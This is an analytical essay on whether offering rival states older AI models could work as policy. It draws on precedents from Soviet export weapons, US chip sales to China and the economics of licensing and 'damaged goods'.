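# Downgraded export versions of weapons and chips as precedents for sharing older AI models with rivals

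## What are downgraded export versions, and what is the equivalent offer for AI?

A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) could give a rival access to its previous generation of AI models while keeping the newest for itself. The idea appears in writing about how the United States and China might step back from a dangerous race. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical future in which an American company, working with its government, builds a system that can do almost all the work people now do remotely. China fears that the United States will use the system to build far stronger ones, and threatens war. The two governments then agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly, and perhaps that China will get the previous generation of models as its share of the benefits. Scher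 and Thiergart consider this scenario plausible but do not predict it.

A downgraded export version is a product that a state or firm sells abroad with less capability than its own version. Sellers of weapons and chips have long offered such products. The Soviet armed forces informally called theirs "monkey models". Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, has sold Chinese customers chips weaker than its best. Each buyer had to decide whether the weaker product was good enough, whether to buy elsewhere and whether to keep building its own. Those decisions are the closest available evidence on how a rival state would respond to an offer of an older AI model, though a model differs from a tank in ways that may make the comparison invalid.

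### Frontier, generation, weights and API access

The behaviour of an AI model depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets them through training, which involves feeding the model huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training is the expensive part. Afterwards, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, change it by further training, and keep using it even if the developer objects.

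Some developers publish their models' weights, also called trained parameters. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one whose weights people can download or run locally, and adds that the label doesn't imply that the training data or code is also released. So a state that received only the weights of an American model would have a working model, but not the training data or code that would help it build the next one.

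The other way to share a model is through an application programming interface (API). The user sends a task over the internet and gets back an answer, while the model and its weights stay on computers that the owner controls. The owner can record what users ask, block some requests, slow the service down or end it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for an American-led partnership of allied states, describes two options. Users in those states could reach the frontier model directly through an API, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed body in a participating state, which would then run the API for users. The second option combines API access with a transfer of the model, and it requires much more trust because it puts a copy in another country.

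The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones, since a developer may hold back something better than anything it sells. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a laboratory with a narrow lead may earn most by keeping its best models to itself and using them to build products that competitors cannot match with previous-generation technology. A state offered last year's model would have the same difficulty as those competitors, because it could test that model but only guess how far it trailed one it had not seen.

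"Generation" is the loosest of these terms. In chips it refers to a family of designs, and buyers can look up which family a chip belongs to. In AI it usually means a major new release, trained with more computing power or better methods, and the developer decides what counts as major. Here, an older model is at least one generation behind its developer's best. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares the market to one for cars sold by model year, in which old capabilities quickly become cheap while the newest stay expensive. This means an older model costs its owner little to give away, but also that it may not impress the state that receives it.

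*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) divides the ways of sharing AI's benefits into sharing resources, access and profits. Offering rivals an older model is a form of sharing access that deliberately limits which models they can use.

### Four ways to sell less

A seller can downgrade a product by removing features. The tanks that the Soviet Union sold to states such as Egypt, Iraq and Syria looked like its own but lacked some of the more advanced equipment. An AI developer could similarly train a model to refuse questions about breaking into computer systems.

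A seller can also offer an older generation of the product, unaltered. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip that the company's newer Blackwell chips had already surpassed (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). The administration reportedly aimed to allow sales of chips about 18 months behind the best.

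Limiting quantity works differently, since each unit may be as good as the seller's own. American rules from January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan think this cap is too generous because it could allow up to 2 million sales. Many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s, and Chinese developers with enough of these chips might train models that compete with American ones. A limit on quality may therefore restrict buyers much less than it appears to unless quantity is also tightly limited.

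The fourth method is to keep control over use. In June 2026 the American government curbed foreign access to Fable and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* both describe the episode, and Axios reports that the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. A government can restrict access to a service in this way, but not to a tank it has already shipped abroad.

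Sellers combine these methods. The H200 sale, for example, pairs an older generation with a cap on the number of chips sold. For AI, "access to the previous generation" could mean access through an API or a copy of the weights. With an API, the owner controls how the older model is used and can also cap how much work it does for the buyer each day. If the seller hands over the weights, it loses both the control and the cap, because the buyer can copy the model and run as many copies as its chips allow.

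### What the seller wants

Four aims come up again and again: revenue, dependence, goodwill and slowing the buyer's own programme.

Revenue is the simplest aim. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to export a range of AI chips to China in exchange for a 15% payment to the US government. A Lawfare podcast debated whether this arrangement is legal, because it resembles an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids. Dependence means that the buyer builds its industry around the seller's product and finds it costly to switch. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes the decision to license the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to the administration's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology.

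Goodwill covers everything other than money that the seller hopes to get in return, and it can be large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a coalition of democracies build military superiority through AI and offer the technology's benefits to a widening circle of countries. Under the plan, as quoted in Max Tegmark's critique *The Hopium Wars*, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they "give up competing with democracies" and take the benefits. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a narrower bargain, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

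The last aim, slowing the buyer's programme, needs no agreement. If the import is good and cheap enough, the buyer's own manufacturers lose customers and the income they would have used to improve their products.

These aims conflict. Selling more or better units raises revenue but also gives the buyer more help. Dependence gives the seller leverage, but the seller uses it by threatening to stop supply, and each threat raises the cut-off risk, which is the buyer's estimate of the chance that supply will end. A buyer that thinks this risk is high has a reason to build its own alternative. A visible downgrade also reduces goodwill, since the buyer knows that the seller is withholding a better version.

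A sale meant to slow one of the buyer's programmes may speed up another. Good imported chips take sales from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, which can slow Chinese chip development, but they also give China's AI laboratories the computing power they lack, which can speed up Chinese models. An imported AI model could similarly take customers from Chinese developers while helping their engineers write code. A seller that has not ranked its aims cannot easily tell whether such a sale worked. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration has not settled these trade-offs and is auctioning access to the highest bidder, which leaves the United States without a coherent strategy for technology competition.

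### A test for satisfaction and catch-up

A buyer counts as satisfied here if it accepts the product, does not turn to another supplier, and cuts back its indigenous programme, meaning its own effort to design and make the product.

Acceptance by itself proves little, because a state can buy every chip on offer while investing heavily in its own factories, and use the imports until those factories are ready. The condition about other suppliers addresses buyers that accept the weaker product and then look elsewhere for a better or cheaper one. American partners already have that choice in AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Chinese models are closing the gap in capability and cost much less. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China can often supply the underlying infrastructure too, free or at a much lower price.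 For China itself, the obvious alternative supplier is Chinese industry, so buying elsewhere and keeping up the indigenous programme are nearly the same thing.

For a seller worried about a race, the most important condition is that the buyer cuts its indigenous programme. It is also the hardest to observe, because governments seldom announce such cuts. The signs to look for are cancelled projects, shrinking budgets and orders that move from domestic makers to the foreign seller.

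The buyer catches up faster if the offer brings its own programme money, urgency or knowledge. Money could come from firms that build profitable products on an imported model and spend the profits on their own research. Urgency comes when a government finds the offer humiliating or unreliable and decides to pay for independence. Knowledge comes from the product itself, because engineers can take a weapon apart and developers can train one model on the outputs of another (distillation).

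Unlike a weapon or a chip, an AI model could do much of the work of building its successor. Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8; a fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid to develop the intermediate models. Whitfill notes that the leader could avoid this by keeping its best models for internal use and releasing weaker ones. Offering rivals an older model would do this. The follower would start from a model one or more generations behind, and whether that is far enough behind depends on what it could already build.

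The test counts only changes that happen "because of the offer". A programme that speeds up after a sale may have been speeding up before it, and a programme that shrinks may have run out of money for other reasons. An offer can also fail one half of the test without failing the other, since a buyer can stay dissatisfied and still learn nothing useful from the product.

### Clients, allies and rivals

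A client depends on the seller for arms, money or protection, and usually cannot make the product itself. An ally shares the seller's main adversaries and may have a strong industry of its own. A rival competes with the seller for military or technological advantage. Governments already sort AI customers this way. In June 2026, the G7 group of rich democracies discussed "trusted partner" access to American models while China was pitching free AI to developing countries (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates*).

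Most of the history of downgraded weapons concerns clients and allies, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to rivals. A client with no tank industry has no tank programme to cut back, so its purchase cannot show that buying a weaker product ends such programmes. A client may also be satisfied with a downgraded tank that can beat its neighbour's, whereas a rival has to compare the offer with what the seller has kept, because it may have to fight the seller.

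Rivals also face a greater risk than allies of being cut off. An ally can expect supplies to continue in a war because it will probably be on the seller's side, but a rival must expect them to stop when it needs them most.

China is also much closer to the frontier in AI than a typical arms client was to the state of the art in tanks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Kyle Chan's written testimony to the House committee on competition with China puts the lag at several months or more. China also exports models, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI. Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) concludes that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently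 in second place. A standing offer of the previous generation, with nothing else attached, looks a lot like such a deal. Evidence from clients can still show how buyers discover a downgrade and how they use a weaker product, but it provides very little information about whether a rival would stop competing.

### A weaker offer compared with a refusal

People arguing over exports to China often conflate the effects of selling a downgraded product with the effects of refusing to sell. The distinction matters because a seller worried that a downgraded product will provoke the buyer has to compare that reaction with the likely reaction to a refusal.

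American chip policy has swung between selling weaker versions and refusing to sell. Before 2022, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, Washington generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies and sold much of the rest. In 2022 the Biden administration dropped that approach in favour of what its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called "as large of a lead as possible", and barred sales of chips above a fixed level of performance. Rhodium Group judges that these controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. If that is right, it is evidence about the effects of refusal, and it counts against offering weaker versions only if Chinese officials see both policies as the same insult. The Trump administration then went back to selling chips some way behind the best, but China had spent the intervening years preparing to do without them, so its response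 reflects the earlier refusal as well as its view of the chips themselves.

Some in the industry think refusing to share older models is the right policy. Anthropic argues in a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and that they largely need to avoid squandering it by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. On that view, sharing an older model would help a competitor, however far behind the frontier the model is. But if the United States refused, China would still have its own models, which are several months behind, so an older American model can satisfy or help China only to the extent that it improves on those.

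## Why might selling a rival a weaker product slow or speed its own programme?

Since the 1980s, economists have asked why a company with a technological lead would let a competitor use its technology, or sell a worse product than it could make. A sale can slow the buyer's own research by reducing the reward for success, but it can also speed that research up by letting the buyer learn how the product works.

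### Licensing to weaken a competitor's reason to do research

Gallini's *Deterrence by market sharing* (1984) studies a company with a patented technology and a competitor that is about to enter the market but has not yet done its research. The company can keep the market to itself for now and risk the competitor developing a better product, or it can give up part of the market by licensing its technology to the competitor for a fee. In Hasson's summary of the result (*Horizontal Licensing*, 2004), the company chooses to license because a competitor with a licence has less reason to do its own research.

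The effect works through the competitor's profits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that research costs 40 and has a 50% chance of producing something worth 100. A competitor with no other income expects to gain 50, which is more than the cost, so it goes ahead. If it already has a licence that earns 30, a successful invention would replace that income and so add only 70. A 50% chance of 70 is worth 35, which is less than the cost, so the competitor doesn't do the research. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this "replacement effect" in 1962 as a reason why established companies innovate less than newcomers. The company in Gallini's model uses a licence to put a newcomer in the position of an established company.

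In this model, the licence brings the buyer income but no useful knowledge. Choi (1995), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, traces Gallini's result to the assumption that a firm's current technology has no effect on its ability to innovate. That assumption may hold for a product that nobody can examine, but a buyer that learns from what it buys could end up better at research as well as richer.

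The size of the gap between the two sides also matters. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) models an industry with two firms and finds that the option to license discourages research when their costs start far apart but encourages it when they start close together. A likely reason is that a firm near the leader has a good chance of inventing something it can license itself. A rival state would not plan to license its best weapons to the seller, so the encouraging effect may not carry over. The discouraging effect may not apply to China's AI programme either, because it depends on a wide starting gap and China is only months behind.

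### Choosing how old a technology to license

*The quality of licensed technology* (Rockett, 1990) models a leader that chooses the age of the technology it licenses and the form of payment. The buyer competes in the same market and may use what it receives to imitate the leader. When newer technology is better, the leader sets its age together with a royalty, a payment on each unit the buyer makes, to earn as much as it can from the licence while discouraging imitation. When newer technology is simply less proven, the leader may license an older version because the contract then obliges it to share less of the profit. A seller that offers an old product therefore does not necessarily fear imitation.

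The threat of imitation does not always lead a seller to hold back. *Domestic Patenting Systems and Foreign Licensing Choices* (Tsai and Mukherjee, 2017) builds on Rockett's model with a foreign seller and a buyer whose country tolerates reverse engineering (working out how a product is made by studying it). The seller cannot collect royalties there, so it charges a single fixed fee. If the buyer's own costs are already low, the seller provides its best technology when transfer is cheap and inferior technology when transfer is expensive.

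Choi explains why a seller might still hold back its best technology. In Choi's model, the seller has a core technology and an inferior, peripheral one. The core technology lets the buyer produce more cheaply, but it also gives the buyer a probability θ of beating the seller to the next generation of the product, which is worth V. The peripheral technology gives the buyer no such chance. If a contract could specify exactly which technology changes hands, the seller would always supply the core technology, because it could add its expected loss, θV, to the fee.

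But much technical knowledge is hard to write down, so a court cannot tell which technology the seller delivered. A seller that has already collected its fee could supply the inferior one. Royalties reduce this incentive, since the seller earns more when the buyer produces more, but they also raise the buyer's costs. As θ and V grow, the royalty needed to deter the seller grows too, and eventually the seller does better by supplying the peripheral technology.

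Choi gives examples of companies that behave this way. A manager at Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company, said the technology it licensed to outsiders was not its most advanced. British companies with radically new products preferred to license older generations of their know-how in India. Choi also cites a survey in which 43% of agreements had a grant-back clause, which obliges the buyer to share its improvements with the seller.

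No court could enforce a grant-back clause between two rival states, and it is hard to imagine a fee that would compensate a government for losing a military lead. The seller's main protection is therefore to withhold the core technology. Deciding how much to withhold is difficult because the buyer knows more than the seller about its own ability to use and refine a technology, and a seller that underestimates a rival's engineers will sell too much. *Technology Licensing and Grantbacks under Hidden Information* (Dutu and Julien, 2009) includes this information gap in its model.

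### Damaging a product on purpose

Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, explain why a company might deliberately make some of its products worse. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) retells one example. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that was identical to its standard one, except for extra chips that IBM had added to make it 50% slower. This let IBM sell to customers who would not have paid the full price, without tempting richer customers away from the fast printer.

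McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, sets out when this pays. The seller has some power over prices, and both versions cost the same amount, c, to make. A customer values the full version at v and the damaged version at λ(v), which is lower. Selling both versions raises profit if the ratio

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, for customers close to the price that the seller would charge if it sold only the full version. In words, the damage has to matter proportionally more to demanding customers than to undemanding ones. If every customer valued the damaged version at 70% of the full one, the seller would do better to sell only the full one. The ideal downgrade keeps the basic functions and removes what only high-paying customers want. Airlines came close to this when they offered cheap fares to travellers who stayed over a Saturday night, which cost holidaymakers little but kept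 business travellers away from home for the weekend. Deneckere and McAfee show that the seller and every type of buyer can end up better off.

A government could aim for a similar split by keeping a product's civilian uses and removing its military ones. However, the customers in this model can only buy one of the two versions or go without. They cannot build a substitute, and they do not threaten the seller.

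Customers can also sometimes restore what a seller has disabled. McAfee describes a cheap Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, although Sharp had hidden the necessary button under the remote control's plastic cover. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach it. A seller that disables part of a product for a rival takes the same risk, and the rival's engineers are much better equipped than those enthusiasts.

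### Build or buy: an illustrative example

In *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, Wilson calls deterrence in markets a "partial analogy" for deterrence between states. These three models leave out two differences that matter a great deal when the buyer is a rival state. A state can lose its supply overnight, whereas a company with a licence can usually go to court if the seller breaks the agreement. A state may also value the product mainly for what it could do in a war against the seller, rather than for the profit it brings.

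Suppose a buyer can spend 40 to develop its own product, which is worth 100 to it, for a net value of 60. It can instead spend 10 to import a weaker product worth 80, for a net value of 70. If nothing else mattered, the buyer would import, and the sale would stop its programme, much as Gallini's model predicts.

Refusing to sell would push the buyer to build its own, since building is better than having nothing. Levine, Mouzakis and Smith (2000), in *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers*, point out that embargoes raise the effective price of imported weapons and so increase the incentive to make them at home. *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* (2010) warns that the result may be worse than the trade the controls were meant to stop, because more countries end up able to design and produce weapons. A severe downgrade can have the same effect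 as an embargo. In the example, the buyer would build if the import's value fell below 70 or its price rose above 20.

The seller might also cut off supply. If it does so with probability s, before the buyer has received any benefit or paid anything, importing is worth 70(1 − s) on average. The buyer builds its own when this is less than 60, which happens when s exceeds 1/7, or about 14%.

The threshold is lower if the buyer's forces or industry already depend on the import, because a cut-off then does further harm. If that harm amounts to 70, importing is worth 70(1 − s) − 70s, and the buyer builds once s exceeds 1/14, or about 7%.

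Buyers of American AI have recent reason to worry about being cut off. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that after the June 2026 curbs on Fable and Mythos, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Allied governments and businesses lost access without warning, and the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. If an ally reacted this way to an interruption of less than three weeks, a rival would probably put the chance of a cut-off well above one in seven.

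Satellite navigation shows that the risk of being cut off can lead countries to build their own version of a product even when the original is free. For years the United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal available to civilians. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe went on to build Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute these projects to the possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS. Prestige and the hope of winning business for domestic industry probably contributed, but the price of GPS cannot explain the projects, and ending the degradation did not remove the need for them.

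The figure of 80 also leaves out how the import's military value to a rival depends on what the seller has kept. The same import could be worth 80 to a state that worries only about its neighbours and 50 to one that worries about the seller. At 50 its net value is 40, so the rival would build its own however reliable the supply.

Prestige also gives a government a reason to build, because it raises the value of a home-made product. In the example, a government that valued this prestige at more than 10 would build even if it trusted the seller completely.

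Selling a rival a weaker product can slow the rival's own programme by taking orders from its factories, which usually learn to make things better and more cheaply with practice. If each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by a fifth, a factory that has made 100 units instead of 400 has missed two doublings, and its unit cost is about 56% higher than it would have been. Lost orders can therefore set a factory back for years, which is part of the reasoning behind the American hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

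The buyer's government can limit this harm by reserving some orders for domestic makers. The country's people also learn from using the import. Pilots and mechanics trained on foreign aircraft know what a domestic aircraft would need to do.

### Studying the import, and buying while building

Engineers can learn still more by taking the product apart. Suppose this cuts the cost of developing the domestic product from 40 to 15. Buying the import and then building yields 100 − 15 − 10 = 75, which is better than importing alone (70) or building without help (60). The buyer now builds even if it sees no risk of a cut-off. Had the seller refused, the buyer would still have built, but at a greater cost. (For a buyer of AI, distillation could serve the same purpose.)

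Even when a buyer learns less from an import, what it learns makes it more sensitive to threats to cut off supply. If studying the import cuts the development cost only to 25, buying and then building yields 65, and a buyer that trusts the seller would keep importing. But provided that the first delivery arrives, the buyer would start to build when the probability of a cut-off reached 1/14, rather than 1/7.

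A state can import a product now while preparing to build its own later, although in all these calculations it must choose one or the other, at least until it has studied the import. Suppose it spends 5 on a small programme that keeps a design team together, and pays the remaining 35 to finish its own product only if the seller stops supply.

| Strategy | Net value if supply continues | Net value if supply ends | Average |
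|---|---|---|---|
| Import only | 70 | 0 | 70 − 70s |
| Build from the start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Import and keep a small programme | 65 | 60 | 65 − 5s |

Importing with a small programme is better than importing alone once s exceeds 1/13, or about 8%. It is also better than building from the start unless a cut-off is certain.

The table overstates the value of the small programme, because a design team would need time to produce a finished weapon or chip after imports stopped. If that delay costs the buyer 20, the combined strategy is best when s is between 1/9 and 1/5. Above 1/5, the buyer should fund the full programme immediately, though it still has good reason to import until its own product is ready.

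A programme can also help the buyer negotiate a lower price. *Incumbency and R&D incentives* models companies that buy technology from newcomers, and finds that a buyer gains bargaining power if it can threaten to imitate what it is offered. The buyer therefore has a reason to keep research staff even when it expects to buy. In the example, if having the small programme led the seller to cut its price from 10 to 5, the saving would cover the programme's cost, and the buyer would want one however small the risk of being cut off.

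### What each model predicts

If Gallini's mechanism applies, the buyer's spending on research should fall after it accepts the offer. The offer also has to come early, because once the buyer in the example has spent more than 10 of the 40 on development, finishing its own product is worth more than the 70 it could get by importing. Selling a weaker product should therefore work better for preventing new programmes than for ending ones that already have factories and staff.

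Rockett's model, which is mainly about the seller, predicts that sellers will adjust the product's age and the payment terms to the risk of imitation, and that successful imitation will be rare. Choi's model predicts that sellers will withhold most from the buyers best able to innovate. If a seller misjudges a buyer's ability and supplies its core technology, the buyer's next product should build on the import and arrive sooner than the buyer's earlier record would suggest.

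*Damaged Goods* models buyers who cannot develop their own product, so it does not predict whether a weaker version would slow or speed a buyer's programme. It does predict that sellers will offer downgraded versions even to harmless customers who could never copy them, and will leave out the features that their best-paying customers want. If a seller supplied the same weak version to friends and rivals alike, revenue would be a more likely motive than slowing anyone's research.

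If the build-or-buy example holds, a buyer worried about supply will import and fund its own programme at the same time. Its domestic spending should jump after an embargo, or the threat of one, even if the product on offer has not changed. If spending instead jumps after the buyer discovers a downgrade, while supply still looks secure, that would suggest its motive is military value or prestige. A buyer that imports heavily and seems to have no programme is harder to interpret, because a small design team costs little and is easy to hide.

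## Did Soviet clients accept weaker weapons?

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union sold arms to dozens of countries, often in weaker versions than its own forces used. Most buyers kept buying for many years, and those that stopped had usually fallen out with Moscow over politics or interrupted deliveries. Nearly all were clients rather than rivals. The exception is China, which asked for help with nuclear weapons as a Soviet ally but had become an adversary by the time it tested one.

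### What the export versions lacked

The MiG-23MS, an export version of the MiG-23 fighter that the Soviet Union sold widely in the Middle East in the 1970s, was much less capable than the standard Soviet version. The standard version had missiles that could hit aircraft too far away to see and an infrared sensor that found targets by their heat. The MiG-23MS had neither, and its radar came from an older fighter, the MiG-21. Its pilot had to get within sight of an enemy before firing, so an opponent with longer-range missiles could shoot it down first.

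The gap in tanks was narrower. The CIA's *Soviet Tank Programs* (1984) estimated the frontal protection of each Soviet tank in millimetres of armour. By 1983 India, Iraq, Syria and Yugoslavia had received the tank it called the T-72M. The M-1981/3 was an improved T-72 that first appeared in a Soviet parade in 1981, and the T-64B was a separate design.

| | T-72M | M-1981/3 | T-64B |
|---|---|---|---|
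| Front of hull, against solid shot | 350 mm | 400–450 mm | 370–440 mm |
| Front of hull, against shaped charges | 450 mm | 450–500 mm | 500–575 mm |
| Turret, against solid shot | 450 mm | 500 mm | 370–440 mm |
| Turret, against shaped charges | 450 mm | 650 mm | 500–575 mm |
| Engine | 780 hp | 850 hp | 700–750 hp |
| Rangefinder | Laser | Laser | Laser |
| Fires guided missiles through its gun | No | No | Yes |

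The improved T-72's turret had 44% more protection than the exported tank's against shaped charges, the usual warheads of anti-tank missiles, which pierce armour with a focused jet of metal. It had only 11% more protection against solid shot, which pierces armour by its speed. The Soviet Union had not exported the T-64 by 1984, even to its Warsaw Pact allies.

These figures are less exact than they look. The analysts admitted that the basic T-72 was the only modern Soviet tank whose frontal armour they knew in reliable detail. They also used "T-72M" for tanks in Soviet units as well as exported ones, though the Soviets used the name only for export models. The table therefore mostly compares an older tank with newer ones, and is weak evidence that anyone deliberately weakened the T-72.

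CIA analysts suspected one hidden downgrade. Exported and domestic versions of the basic T-72 looked identical from outside, but the exported tanks had a poor lining against nuclear radiation. It seemed less effective than the lining in Polish T-55s, which were a generation older, and the analysts thought the Soviet army's own T-72s might have something better.

Ammunition was easier to downgrade because the seller did not have to alter the tank. The Soviet Union made the 3BM17 armour-piercing round specifically for export. At 2,000 metres it could not penetrate as much sloped armour as the Soviet army's 3BM15, but it was still the best round of its kind that many clients could get. A seller that controls the ammunition can also make a tank stronger or weaker after delivery.

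Poor training had a similar effect. According to the CIA's *Soviet Arms* (1985), pilots from Mozambique who trained in the Soviet Union in the late 1970s learned only the basics of flying their advanced fighters. The agency attributed this to Soviet secrecy and noted that it also kept clients dependent.

### Suvorov's explanation and its critics

*Inside the Soviet Army* (Suvorov, 1982) introduced many Western readers to the phrase "monkey model". Suvorov is the pseudonym of a Soviet officer who defected after fifteen years of service. He wrote that Soviet designers prepared a simplified version of each complex weapon so that factories could produce it quickly if a war lasted more than a few weeks and used up the army's front-line stocks. Exporting the simplified version in peacetime, he wrote, gave the factories practice. Soviet sellers presented it to foreign buyers as the latest equipment,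 and any Western intelligence service that obtained one would underestimate the version the Soviet army used.

General Sir John Hackett, who wrote the book's foreword, trusted Suvorov on what a junior officer would have seen firsthand but doubted some of his interpretation. The same caution applies here, because an officer could compare two vehicles in a depot without knowing why officials in Moscow had approved both.

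The story about wartime production is plausible. The CIA found that the main Soviet tank plants had a lot of spare capacity, and that the supply of key components would probably limit production in a war. Czechoslovakia had already fallen short of its plan to build about 300 T-72s a year under licence, mainly because it could not get enough parts. A simpler tank would have eased such shortages, but that does not prove that anyone designed the export versions for this purpose.

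If the Soviet Union meant to deceive Western intelligence, it had limited success. By 1984 the American analysts suspected that exported T-72s might be worse than Soviet ones. Suvorov's book, published two years earlier, may have helped. The analysts did not underrate the Soviet army's newest tanks either, judging that these could defeat any tank NATO then had in service at normal battle ranges. But they knew so little about the armour of the other modern tanks that they could not reliably predict how NATO's anti-tank weapons would perform.

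Some specialists think the label "monkey model" is mostly wrong. Below the Turret Ring, a blog on armoured vehicles that draws on books by Steven Zaloga and Rolf Hilmes, counts nine export versions of the T-72 and argues that only the T-72M deserves the name. That tank combined features of a newer Soviet model with an older gun and a plain steel turret. Warsaw Pact members and other buyers received separate versions of the T-72M and its successor, the T-72M1, but these differed only in their protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The T-72M1's main disadvantage was its age, since it entered production in 1982, three years after the Soviet tank it was modelled on.

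A blog is weak evidence for a claim about Soviet export policy, but the CIA independently reached a similar view. Its analysts thought that the T-72 variant Poland and Czechoslovakia were building for the Warsaw Pact was the same one that had gone to India, Iraq and Syria. The Warsaw Pact allies did not receive larger deliveries either. In the early 1980s, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania each had one battalion of T-72s, while India, Iraq, Libya and Syria had all bought substantial numbers.

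A client with a new T-72M had a better tank than most Soviet crews did. The Soviet army still held about 34,000 T-54s, T-55s and T-62s, compared with about 16,000 T-64s and T-72s. The T-72M was weak only next to the Soviet tanks that faced NATO in central Europe, and no client expected to fight those.

This pattern fits the economics of damaged goods better than it fits a plan to hold buyers back. An army preparing for war with its neighbour needs protection against nuclear fallout much less than one preparing for war with NATO, so the seller could leave it out and lose few sales. The MiG-23MS is harder to explain this way, because its buyers in the Middle East faced an Israeli air force with modern American aircraft and would have paid for better missiles. The usual explanation is that Moscow considered the standard MiG-23 too advanced to send to developing countries.

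### Why clients stayed or left

By the CIA's count, 35 non-Communist developing countries had depended on the Soviet bloc for arms at some point since 1954, and only seven had ended the relationship by 1985. In Ghana, Indonesia, Sudan and Grenada, the break followed a coup or an attempted coup. Bangladesh moved away under a president who preferred China and the United States. Egypt and Somalia left largely because Moscow had interrupted deliveries to make them change their policies. The CIA did not list weak equipment as the reason for any of the seven breaks. Its analysts were studying Soviet influence and may have missed complaints about quality, but they would probably have noticed if poor weapons had driven several clients away.

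Clients that kept buying Soviet weapons did not necessarily like them. The analysts examined 16 countries that had come to depend on Soviet-bloc arms since 1974. Price and speed attracted most of them, and five had turned to the bloc only after Western governments refused to sell. Jordan, which was not among the 16, bought Soviet air-defence missiles in 1981 because Washington would not supply the weapons it wanted, though King Hussein still preferred American equipment. Such buyers accepted Soviet weapons but would have gone elsewhere if they could, so they do not meet the standard for satisfaction used here.

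Competition also led the Soviet Union to downgrade its exports less. As Western sellers began to offer more sophisticated weapons in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to keep selected clients by supplying them with some of its most advanced systems. Angola, for example, received MiG-23s and attack helicopters even though it was behind on its payments.

Among Soviet clients, Egypt came closest to breaking with Moscow over weapons. President Anwar Sadat complained that Moscow was withholding offensive weapons that Egypt needed against Israel, and he expelled the Soviet military advisers in 1972. He objected more to refusals and delays than to downgraded versions of the arms that arrived. Major deliveries continued after the expulsion, and Egypt used them to prepare for the war of October 1973.

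Egypt had put up with being refused weapons for several years, but it broke with the Soviet Union within about two years of Moscow curtailing shipments in 1975 to make Sadat reconsider his policies. In 1976 and 1977 Sadat closed the Soviet military facilities in Egypt, cancelled the friendship treaty and looked to the West for arms. Better weapons might not have kept Egypt as a client, because Sadat had come to believe that only the United States could persuade Israel to return the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967.

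Weapon quality is a less plausible explanation for Somalia's break with the Soviet Union, because better tanks would not have made up for Moscow arming Somalia's main enemy, Ethiopia. Moscow halted arms deliveries to Somalia in the mid-1970s because President Siad would not give up his claim to the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia, and then offered weapons to Ethiopia. Siad expelled the Soviet advisers in 1977.

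Syria had the best reason to complain about the quality of its Soviet weapons. In June 1982 Israel shot down dozens of Syrian aircraft over Lebanon and destroyed most of Syria's Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile batteries there. That August, the CIA's *The Falkland Islands and Lebanon Crises* (1982) predicted that the success of American and Israeli equipment would markedly affect what developing countries bought. Syria nevertheless stayed with its supplier and got better weapons. In early 1983 the Soviet Union sent it long-range S-200 anti-aircraft missiles, with Soviet crews to operate them.

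Syria wanted an upgrade because its equipment was poor, though Israeli training, jamming and tactics also contributed to its defeat. It got one for political reasons. Syria could not expect comparable weapons from the West while it was fighting Israel, and Moscow could not let its most visible client be humiliated again. According to the CIA, Syria was one of several important clients that used crises to make the Soviet Union supply arms it had previously refused. A buyer with this kind of leverage can press for something better when it is offered a downgraded version.

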